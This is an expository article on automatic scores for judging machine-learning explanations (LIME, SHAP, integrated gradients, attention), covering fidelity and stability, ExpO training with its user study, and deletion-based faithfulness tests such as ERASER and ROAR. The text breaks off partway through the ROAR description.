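# Automatic scores for the quality of machine-learning explanations

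## What an explanation score is meant to measure

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes millions or billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. The finished model may predict very well, but nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular input led to a particular output. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain this. Its many methods often contradict one another about the same model, and researchers have also developed ways to score them. Some scoring involves people, but much of it is automatic, with a formula or an experiment run entirely on computers producing a number for how good an explanation is.

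A model that judges film reviews might read "Slow and poorly acted, but the music is lovely" and return 0.2, its estimate of the probability that the review is positive. An *explainer* is a procedure that takes the trained model and this review and returns an explanation of the 0.2. The most common kind of explanation is an *attribution*, which gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. Here "poorly" might get −0.30, "slow" −0.15, "acted" −0.05 and "lovely" +0.20, with every other word at zero. Adding these numbers to a neutral starting value of 0.5 gives 0.2. For an image, the parts are pixels, and the attribution is called a *saliency map* when drawn as a heatmap over the picture.

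### Where the numbers come from

Four explainers come up again and again in work on scoring. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's insides. It deletes random sets of words from the review, records the model's output on each damaged version, and fits a simple linear model (one weight per word) to those outputs. The fit minimises

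$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the real model's output on the damaged review $z$, $g(z)$ is the linear model's guess, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. The weights of $g$ are the explanation.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP reveals the words one at a time, measures how much each one shifts the expected output, and averages those shifts over every possible order. Even nine words have 362,880 orders, so practical versions approximate this average.

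Integrated gradients works with slopes. The gradient of the output with respect to an input number measures how fast the output moves when that number changes slightly, which sounds like importance but can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Their method therefore starts from a neutral baseline (a black image, or a text of all-zero word vectors), moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way. For input number $i$, with baseline $x'$ and real input $x$, the attribution is

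$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The last of the four is attention, which takes almost no extra work. Many language models contain a layer that gives words positive weights adding up to one and passes on the weighted average of the words' internal representations. Researchers use each word's weight as the measure of its importance.

### How far explainers disagree

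*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) ran seven explainers on one sentiment model and kept the 10% of words that each ranked highest. The table gives the share of those words that two explainers have in common. Gradient norm and gradient × input use the gradient at the input directly, DeepLIFT compares the model's activity with its activity on a reference input, and layer conductance is related to integrated gradients.

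| | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | LIME | DeepLIFT | Layer conductance | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.27 | | | | | |
| LIME | 0.13 | 0.11 | | | | |
| DeepLIFT | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.11 | | | |
| Layer conductance | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 | | |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.49 | |
| Attention | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

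Words picked at random would overlap by 0.10. Twenty of the 21 pairs of explainers overlap by between 0.11 and 0.30, and the two closely related explainers overlap by 0.49. In a review of 180 words, the top tenth is 18 words, so two explainers with an overlap of 0.2 share three or four of them, compared with about two by chance. LIME's overlap with any other explainer is at most 0.16.

If an explainer marks "the" as the most important word in the review, either the explainer has failed or the model really relies on an uninformative word, and the highlighted words look the same in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues found that in every empirical test they could think of, a bad result could come from the model, the explainer, or the unnatural inputs that the test had created. They turned instead to axioms, which are general properties that any attribution ought to have.

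The axioms rule out some attribution methods but still allow more than one. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, since it is the smaller one along the whole path. Averaging over orders, as SHAP does, gives each number one half, because the output rises only when whichever number changes last is changed. Both answers satisfy the axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

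The sharpest dispute was over whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined a negative film review that a model had scored 0.01. The model's attention fell heavily on the word "waste", which seems a good explanation of the score. Keeping the rest of the model fixed, they found a different set of attention weights that emphasized "was" and still gave 0.01. If both sets produce the same output, it is hard to argue that the first gives the reason for it. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights of trained models and reached a milder conclusion, that attention "noisily predicts" what matters to the model but is not a fail-safe indicator. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not rule out attention as an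 explanation altogether, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one. Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation must achieve to count as one.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

People often confuse three qualities of an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. *Plausibility* is how convincing it looks to a person. *Usefulness* is how much it improves a person's measured performance on a stated task. The first two definitions follow *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which also presents a hypothetical case in which faithfulness and usefulness diverge.

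A hypothetical system highlights words in film reviews to explain a sentiment model's outputs. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, such as "music" or "acted". When the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the model when the highlights look sensible and ignore it when they don't, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model reached its output. A real system is unlikely to do this so reliably, because it would need to detect the model's errors. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between sensible-looking explanations and correct outputs will produce some of the same benefit.

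Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to detect snow. When it mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME's explanation pointed to the snowy background, which is an absurd way to recognise a wolf but a correct account of what the classifier did. The explanations were also useful. Ribeiro's team showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a likely cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change, though probably not most of it.

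A plausible explanation can also be harmful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model made the prediction. They think this may be the worst case, since the judge acts on reasons that the model did not use.

They conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor can users' performance stand in for faithfulness, as the punctuation example shows. What remains is indirect evidence, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions underneath the tests in use:

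- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On this assumption a tester can treat the explanation as a small model and check whether it reproduces the big model's outputs.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them. Explanations of two nearly identical reviews should then be nearly identical too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Deleting the words that an explanation marks should then move the output a lot.

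None of these is safe. The third is clearly a poor fit for a phrase like "not bad", where neither word makes a fixed contribution of its own. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse it, and they expect every explainer to fail some test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful an explainer is, and for which models and inputs, than whether it is faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view, along with the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility.

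### Evaluation with people and without

If explanations are meant to be useful, the direct approach is to measure their usefulness. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort evaluations into three levels by how directly they do this. At the top level, real users do the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, and the experimenter counts the errors. At the middle level, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from an input and its explanation. The bottom level uses a formal quantity as a proxy for quality, such as how few words the explanation uses, and involves no people.

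Evaluation at the bottom level is cheap, needs no ethics approval, and can compare thousands of variants of an explainer in the time it takes to recruit participants for a human study. It also avoids human judges' bias towards simple explanations that match what they already expect. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a stand-in quantity most appropriate once human studies have shown that it correlates with what people need. Their position is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's ban on human judges, because a faithfulness score needs testing with people only when someone infers from it that the explanation will help.

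Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method at twelve major computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020. Of these papers, 33% offered only a few examples that looked right, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% ran a study with users. Experts in the relevant field took part in 23% of those user studies, or about one in twenty of all the papers. Quantitative evaluation became somewhat more common over the period, while user studies stayed at around 20%.

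The review also divides quality into twelve properties. Of the papers with quantitative results, 73 measured only one property, often plausibility, which Nauta and colleagues call coherence. The review lists only two papers with automatic tests that imitate a user at work, one of which is the original LIME paper.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) provide a more recent survey, of automatic scores only, in *Unifying VXAI*. They found 362 publications that each proposed a score or a variant of one, and sorted the results into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly target faithfulness and twelve plausibility. They report that the field lacks agreement on when to use which score, and that most scores have no threshold for what counts as good. The largest group, with 119 sources, compares an explanation with a known right answer. This comparison tests faithfulness when the experimenter built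 the data so that the model must rely on certain features, but leans towards plausibility when human annotators marked the words they thought should matter. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test the scores against one another or against people, and they say that automatic scores cannot replace human assessment of whether an explanation helps.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that papers use the same word for different formulas, and that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability or even fidelity. It also gives a reason to doubt that any single score could predict usefulness everywhere, since an explainer that suits one user may not suit another. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs a short list with no false entries, because acting on a false entry wastes effort. A scientist looking for protein interactions has time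 to go through a long list and discard false entries, but will miss a discovery if the list omits a true one.

The open question is when a score computed without people predicts how much an explanation helps them. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim listed a version of this question first among their open problems. They imagined answering it with a large table that had a row for each real task and a column for each method, with each cell recording the performance that people reached. Filling each cell would require an experiment in a real application. The automatic frameworks that followed were designed to need less experimentation. Plumb and colleagues (2020) score how well an explanation predicts the model's behavior on nearby inputs, Kim and colleagues (2021) test saliency maps on models whose reasoning they know in advance, and Pruthi and colleagues replace the human learner with a second model.

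## Plumb et al. 2020: does the explanation predict the model near this input?

A LIME explanation is a small model, so you can give it a slightly different input and get a prediction of what the real model would return. In *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2020) score explanations by how close these predictions are to the real model's outputs.

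Such guesses are most clearly useful when someone wants a different output. In a workshop version with the same title, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) imagine a man called Bob whose loan application a model has rejected. Bob needs to know how changing his application would affect the model's decision.

This score only makes sense for features that mean something on their own, such as income or the concentration of a chemical. Few people need to know how the model's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter, so for images Plumb and colleagues use a different score, stability.

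### The three scores

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input, and $g$ the explanation, usually a linear function. The neighbourhood $N_x$ is a rule for drawing inputs near $x$. *Neighbourhood fidelity* is the average squared gap between explanation and model over those inputs:

$$F(f,g,N_x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[(g(x')-f(x'))^2\bigr]$$

Despite the name, lower is better. *Point fidelity* is the same formula with a neighbourhood that contains only $x$, which leaves $(g(x)-f(x))^2$. *Stability* compares explanations with each other. If $e(x,f)$ is the list of weights that the explainer returns at $x$, then

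$$S(f,e,N_x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[\lVert e(x,f)-e(x',f)\rVert_2^2\bigr]$$

which is the average squared distance between the explanation at $x$ and the explanations at its neighbours. Again, lower is better. All three scores come from earlier work, including the original LIME paper.

For example, the model $f(x)=x^2$ outputs 1 at $x=1$, and the obvious explanation there is the tangent line $2x-1$. The gap between the model and the tangent is $(x-1)^2$. At the points 0.9, 1 and 1.1, the squared gaps are 0.0001, 0 and 0.0001, averaging about 0.00007. At 0.5, 1 and 1.5, they are 0.0625, 0 and 0.0625, averaging about 0.042. The table adds two other explanations, the line that best fits the three more widely spaced points and a flat line that ignores $x$.

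| Explanation at x = 1 | Point fidelity | Neighbourhood fidelity on 0.9, 1, 1.1 | Neighbourhood fidelity on 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 1 (tangent) | 0 | 0.00007 | 0.042 |
| 2x − 5/6 (best fit to the wider points) | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.014 |
| 1 (flat) | 0 | 0.027 | 0.71 |

Point fidelity gives a perfect score of zero to any line that matches the model's output at the input being explained, so the tangent and the flat line score the same. Plumb and colleagues know this can make the measure misleading, and report it mainly because earlier papers did.

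Neighbourhood fidelity does separate the two, but both the size of the score and the ranking depend on the chosen neighbourhood. Widening it makes the tangent's error 625 times larger, though neither the model nor the explanation has changed. The tangent scores best by far on the narrow points but worse than the best-fit line on the wide ones. Yet the two lines have the same slope, so they give the same attribution, that raising $x$ by one adds 2 to the output, and differ only in a constant that a user may never see.

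Stability also depends on the neighbourhood. The slope of the tangent to $x^2$ is $2x$, so at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 the explainer returns 1.8, 2 and 2.2. The average squared difference from the slope at 1 is about 0.027. At 0.5, 1 and 1.5 the explainer returns 1, 2 and 3, and the average is about 0.67.

Plumb and colleagues drew neighbours by adding random noise to each feature, with a standard deviation one tenth of the feature's own. They tried other widths on a dataset of house prices and found that LIME's error grew only slowly as the neighbourhood widened, so their comparisons probably don't depend on this choice. A harder problem is that every explainer has its own built-in neighbourhood, which may not match the one used for scoring. Plumb and colleagues left this problem to future work in the 2019 version.

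### ExpO: training the model to be explainable

If an explanation scores badly, the usual response is to look for a better explainer. Plumb and colleagues change the model instead. Their method, ExpO (short for explanation-based optimization), adds a penalty during training for being hard to explain. Ordinary training minimises the average prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ over the $N$ training examples. ExpO minimises

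$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(\mathcal{L}(f,x_i,y_i)+\gamma\,\mathcal{R}(f,N^{\text{reg}}_{x_i})\Bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the penalty, $\gamma$ sets how much it counts, and $N^{\text{reg}}$ is the neighbourhood used in training. Running LIME itself at every training step could be too slow, and the training algorithm might not be able to compute gradients through it. Algorithm 1 in the paper therefore uses a simpler stand-in:

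1. Sample $m$ points near the training input.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Fit a linear function to those outputs by least squares.
4. Return the average squared error of the fit as the penalty.

For $x^2$ with the sample points 0.5, 1 and 1.5, step 3 gives the line $2x-5/6$ and step 4 gives 0.014. The line is already the best available, so the only way to lower the penalty is to change the model, and training makes the curve straighter. Minimizing the penalty alone could produce a useless model, since one that returned the same price for every house would get a perfect zero on all three scores. The formula includes the prediction loss to prevent this.

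With $d$ features and $m$ sample points, each penalty takes on the order of $d^3+d^2m$ operations, plus $m$ runs of the model. $m$ must be at least $d$, because a linear function with $d$ weights can pass exactly through fewer than $d$ points, and the penalty would then be zero whatever the model did. So the amount of computation grows at least with the cube of the number of features. One referee in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2020) thought this severely limited the method, since the models that most need explaining tend to have many inputs.

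ExpO-1D, a version that needs less computation, picks one feature at random at each step, varies only that feature, and penalises the error of a line fitted in that direction. Apart from running the model, the amount of computation does not depend on the number of features. On a dataset with 90 features, ExpO-1D made each training step about twice as fast.

### What the training achieved

Plumb and colleagues trained neural networks on seven datasets where the output is a number, such as a house price or the release year of a song. They rescaled every feature and target to a variance of one, so always guessing the average would give a prediction error of about 1. The table shows averages over 20 runs for six of the datasets and omits the seventh, which is so close to linear that all its errors are tiny.

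| Dataset | Prediction error, normal → ExpO | LIME neighbourhood fidelity, normal → ExpO | LIME stability, normal → ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.0011 → 0.0001 |
| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| Housing | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.0047 → 0.0012 |
| Music | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.0110 → 0.0023 |
| Red wine | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 0.0013 → 0.00007 |
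| Song release year | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 | 0.037 → 0.0017 |

For housing, the explanation's typical error fell from about 0.37 to 0.24 standard deviations of price, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Fidelity improved least on communities (28%) and most on red wine (92%). ExpO-1D did almost as well on housing (squared error 0.064) but much less well on cars (squared error 0.029).

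For one example house, training the model with ExpO-1D reduced LIME's error from 1.15 to 0.02. It also shortened the explanation from eleven features with non-zero weights, after rounding, to seven.

Two of the NeurIPS referees noted that ExpO improved the very scores it was training for. Two of the results show slightly more than that. The scores were measured on inputs the model had not seen in training, so the effect carries over to new cases. They also improved for a second explainer, MAPLE, which learns its neighbourhoods from the data and which ExpO never used. On the housing data, MAPLE's neighbourhood error halved, from 0.066 to 0.033.

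Standard penalties on the size of a network's weights had little effect by comparison. They reduced LIME's housing error from 0.14 to 0.13 at one setting and 0.12 at the other. This makes sense because a steep straight line has a large weight but is still easy to explain.

One test used a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. LIME's error in predicting the model's score for one of the two outcomes fell from 0.182 to 0.051, and the model's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 83.4%.

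For images, Plumb and colleagues used a simpler penalty, the average squared change in the model's output between an input and its neighbours. On handwritten digits, this improved the stability score of saliency maps from 6.94 to 0.0008 with accuracy still at 99%, and the maps looked cleaner. Some of that drop may only reflect smaller gradients, because a penalty that flattens the model should shrink them and the stability formula doesn't correct for scale. If every gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size, the score improves a hundredfold even though the maps show exactly the same pattern.

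### The user study

None of this shows that the explanations help anyone, so Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them a simplified version of Bob's problem. Each participant saw a house and had to bring the model's predicted price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, by a fixed amount. They got a new explanation after every change. Plumb and colleagues counted how many changes each participant needed.

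The normal model and the ExpO model appeared side by side in random order, with the same starting house. The screen gave features names like "Item 7", so participants could not use their knowledge of houses. It also hid the signs of the weights, so that pressing the plus button should always raise the price by the amount shown. Everyone did five rounds.

Most rounds took between 5 and 20 steps, but a few took hundreds, which looked like random clicking. Plumb and colleagues excluded anyone with a round in the top 1% for length, leaving 54 people. These participants needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model, about 30% fewer than the 11.45 they needed with the normal model (p = 0.001). The ExpO model's explanations were more useful according to 28 participants, while 11 chose the normal model's and 15 had no preference. Similarly, 26 said the ExpO model's explanations better matched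 how they expected the price to change, 11 said the normal model's did, and 17 were undecided.

The participants' comments mostly support the obvious reading. One wrote that the ExpO model "seemed to do what I expected more often". Those who preferred the normal model mostly talked about speed. Plumb and colleagues suspect that some of them were lucky, because the price can jump into the target range by accident when the explanation is poor.

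People may also learn or guess things that the explanation doesn't tell them. So Plumb and colleagues ran the task with an algorithmic agent that knows only the current price $y$, the target $t$ and the weights $c_i$ in the explanation. It gives each feature a score

$$s_i=-\lambda\,\bigl|\,|c_i|-|y-t|\,\bigr|$$

which is highest when the promised change is closest to the change still needed. It then picks feature $i$ with probability $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. With $\lambda=0$ the agent ignores the explanation and chooses at random. With a very large $\lambda$ it always takes the best-looking feature, and can get stuck going back and forth forever, which is why some randomness is useful. The agent also finished sooner on the ExpO model. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, who train their simulated users on the task, class this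 one as a hand-designed heuristic and do not count its performance as matching that of people.

### Does this make fidelity a good proxy?

Plumb and colleagues conclude that fidelity and stability are good proxies for interpretability, and remain so after a model is trained to optimise them. The second claim is more interesting because scores often become much less meaningful once someone optimises them. Here, the optimised model was easier for people to work with.

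The first claim is much weaker than it sounds, mainly because the study compared two models with the same kind of explanation. Researchers normally use fidelity to choose between explainers for a model they already have, and the study has no data on that. It also doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the model. A model that is closer to linear responds more regularly to each button press, so people might reach the target faster on it even without an explanation. The study had no group without explanations, which would have settled this. The agent could have helped, since it doesn't use the explanation at $\lambda=0$, so any gap between the models at that setting must come from the models themselves. Plumb and colleagues plot this setting but don't discuss what it implies.

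Even if the explanations fully account for the result, it is unclear which of their properties was responsible. Fidelity and stability improved together on the housing data, and the explanations may also have been shorter, as in the example above.

Neighbourhood fidelity measures how well an explanation predicts the output after a small change to the input. Participants had to make small changes to the input to get a particular output, with the explanation's prediction printed next to each button, so better predictions were very likely to help. The study showed that the improvement was large enough for ordinary people to notice and use, even though Plumb and colleagues had not matched the participants' steps to the scoring neighbourhood. It is weak evidence about other uses, such as a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis.

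One NeurIPS referee wanted the user study to include other explanation methods, and another would have liked the hypotheses registered in advance. Chen and colleagues later compared methods by asking people whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. People did better with LIME than with SHAP or no explanation. This fits the idea that an explanation helps people predict changes in the output if it is built to predict them, which SHAP's numbers are not. On other tasks, more faithful explanations may not be more helpful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that attributions for image models were about equally faithful whether or not they helped people.

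### Which neighbours count

Fidelity and stability are still in regular use. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) rates variants of LIME on both, but measures fidelity as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the explanation accounts for. This removes much of the trouble with scale. For the tangent to $x^2$, $R^2$ is 0.998 on the narrow points and 0.94 on the wide ones, while squared error differs 625-fold.

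It still leaves open how far from the input to measure fidelity. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) found that LIME's fidelity on a simple two-dimensional dataset was significantly worse at small distances than at large ones, because the model's overall shape had too much influence on the fitted line. This is the reverse of what one would expect from a local explanation, which should be at its best close to the input.

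Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, shows how an average can hide this. He fitted simple explanations at 50 points where a neural network was almost undecided between two classes, and measured the squared error at different distances. Within 0.3 of the point the error was 0.1094, between 0.3 and 0.7 it was 0.0838, and beyond that 0.0437. But the neighbourhood put only 4.3% of its samples in the inner zone and 78.3% in the outer one, so the overall error came to

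$$0.043\times0.1094+0.174\times0.0838+0.783\times0.0437\approx0.054$$

which is about half the error near the input that the explanation is supposed to be about. Burger also compares each explanation with a constant guess, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the constant. The explanations average 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the point. Since he chose points on the boundary between the classes, where a network's output tends to change quickly, the contrast may be milder elsewhere.

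Shrinking the neighbourhood is the natural remedy, but it can make LIME's explanations worse. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel (2022) narrowed the neighbourhood on a wine dataset until every feature in the explanation had a weight of zero.

Some neighbours could not exist. Burger added random noise to census records with five features, including capital gains and capital losses, and 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, mostly because one of those two amounts had become negative. When both amounts start at zero, as they often do, noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four, however small the noise is. One explanation can therefore score better than another on fidelity because of people who could not exist. The problem depends heavily on the features, though. With a different set of six, LIME's own sampling broke the constraints only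 0.2% of the time.

A good score also doesn't establish which features matter. For 250 census records, Burger shuffled feature values among the neighbours before fitting the explanation. The average squared error on real nearby records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the feature with the largest weight changed in 16% to 20% of cases. Drawing a new sample of neighbours without shuffling changed it in 8%. Bob could get two explanations with equally good fidelity but different advice about what to fix first.

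### Stability and the constant explanation

Stability has a simpler flaw. An explainer that returns the same weights for every input gets a perfect stability of zero, whatever the model does. For $x^2$, it could give a slope of 2 everywhere, including at $x=10$, where the true slope is 20. An accurate explainer of $x^2$ can never reach zero, because the slope changes from one input to the next. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, note that "a vacuous constant explanation" is also the best possible explanation by a closely related score, which takes the largest change in the explanation instead of the average.

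Stability can still be useful. Yeh and colleagues smoothed explanations by averaging each one with those of nearby inputs, and in most cases a moderate amount of smoothing also made them more faithful. Their measure of faithfulness, infidelity, is based on how well the explanation predicts the *change* in output when the input changes. It therefore gives the lines $2x-1$ and $2x-5/6$ the same score, which avoids the problem of the invisible constant. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also accepts that a constant explanation can be perfectly reliable but nearly useless, and recommends pairing any reliability score with a check that the explanation is useful.

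A theoretical argument supports Plumb and colleagues' decision to work on the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some possible behaviour of the model on other inputs that the output alone leaves open. If the user knows only that the model is a smooth function, its slope at one point is not informative, since the function could bend away immediately. The slope becomes informative once the user knows that the function can't be too steep or bend too sharply. Suppose a function has output 1 and slope 2 at $x=1$. With no limit on bending, its value at 1.5 could be anything. If its slope changes by at most 2 for each unit of $x$, the value must lie between 1.75 and 2.25. The function $x^2$ meets these conditions, and its value there is 2.25.

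ExpO pushes models towards this well-behaved kind, but the user has to know that it has done so. One way to tell them would be to report the neighbourhood error next to each explanation, though an average error gives less assurance than a guaranteed limit.

Training for fidelity does not necessarily improve other scores. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, adapted ExpO to images and measured two scores based on removing or restoring the pixels that an explanation marks as important. Both scores improved for 38.7% of test images after training for fidelity and 41.9% after training for stability, compared with 34.6% after ordinary further training. When they trained directly on the two pixel scores, both improved for 57.8% of images. The test is a little unfair to the fidelity version of ExpO, because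 Plumb and colleagues designed its penalty for features such as income, not for pixels.

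## Sufficiency and comprehensiveness: deleting what the explanation marks

Neighbourhood fidelity only works for explanations that predict the model's output, and many attributions don't. A list of the three most important words in a review, for example, contains no number to compare with the model's output. But if the model relied on those words, its output should drop when they are deleted and stay about the same when all the other words are deleted. Most automatic tests of faithfulness check one of these two expectations.

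### The two scores

The standard names and formulas come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets in which people have highlighted the evidence for each answer. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text $x$, let $r$ be the words that the explanation marks, and let $x\setminus r$ be the text without them. Then

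$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r).$$

High comprehensiveness scores are good. Low sufficiency scores are also good, despite the name, because they mean that the marked words alone give nearly the same output as the whole text.

Suppose a model gives "A superb film, if a little long, with a fine cast" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an explainer marks "superb". The word alone gets 0.85, and the review without it gets 0.40. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, so the explanation does well on both.

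Redundant words can make comprehensiveness misleadingly low. If the review also contained the word "wonderful", deleting "superb" might lower the output only to 0.90. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.05, even if the model relied on both words. The explanation's length also matters, since marking the whole review gives a perfect sufficiency of zero. DeYoung and colleagues therefore use fixed lengths, taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in the explainer's ranking and averaging the results.

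The table gives their scores for one model on film reviews. The first column shows how well each ranking agrees with the words people highlighted.

| Ranking of words | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
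| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with people but has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real explainers, so it looks more plausible than faithful. LIME shows the reverse pattern and also does well on most of the other datasets. This may be partly because LIME and the scores both work by deleting words and observing how the output changes. Pruthi and colleagues later compared such rankings with those from their own test, in which a second model learns from the explanations.

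LIME's sufficiency score looks odd on another dataset, BoolQ, which pairs yes/no questions with Wikipedia passages. The score was −0.154, which means that the model was, on average, more confident when given a few scattered words than when given the passage.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A single pixel rarely matters much, so for images researchers delete pixels gradually, most important first, and record the output after each step. The resulting *deletion curve* falls quickly if the explanation is good. For an *insertion curve*, they start from a blank or blurred image and add the most important pixels first, so a good explanation makes the curve rise quickly. Deletion is a gradual form of comprehensiveness, and insertion is a gradual form of sufficiency. Yoshikawa and Iwata used these two pixel scores in training.

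Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give a common formula for turning a deletion curve into one number. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $L$ deletion steps, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\bigr),$$

averaged over all images. Suppose the output starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 in three steps. The drops from the starting value are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and the score is 1.6/4 = 0.40. Another explainer might pick the same three regions in a worse order, so that the output goes to 0.85, 0.7 and 0.2. Its score is only 0.24.

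Deleting a pixel, however, means giving it some other colour, because an image can't have a hole in it. Researchers have used black, the dataset's average colour, random colours and blurring, often without saying why.

### Is it importance or strangeness?

A photograph covered in grey dots or a review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data. The model's output may change because the input is strange, whether or not the deleted parts mattered.

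Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information, so the first network must have failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

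Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. For a given trained model, removing the words clearly caused the change in output, since nothing else changed. They worry about where the new output comes from. They imagine a model that has learned from a dictionary to rate single words as positive or negative. To measure the importance of "superb", a tester replaces it with a special mask symbol and checks how much the output changes. The model never saw this symbol in training, so its output for the symbol depends on the network's random starting weights and on design choices, not on anything it learned.

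If the mask happens to get 0.9 for positive, "superb" looks unimportant and "awful" looks crucial. If it gets 0.1, the reverse is true. People expect a word's importance to reflect what the model learned from data, and here it doesn't.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' answer is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
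2. Replace the most important 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged training images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the explainer.

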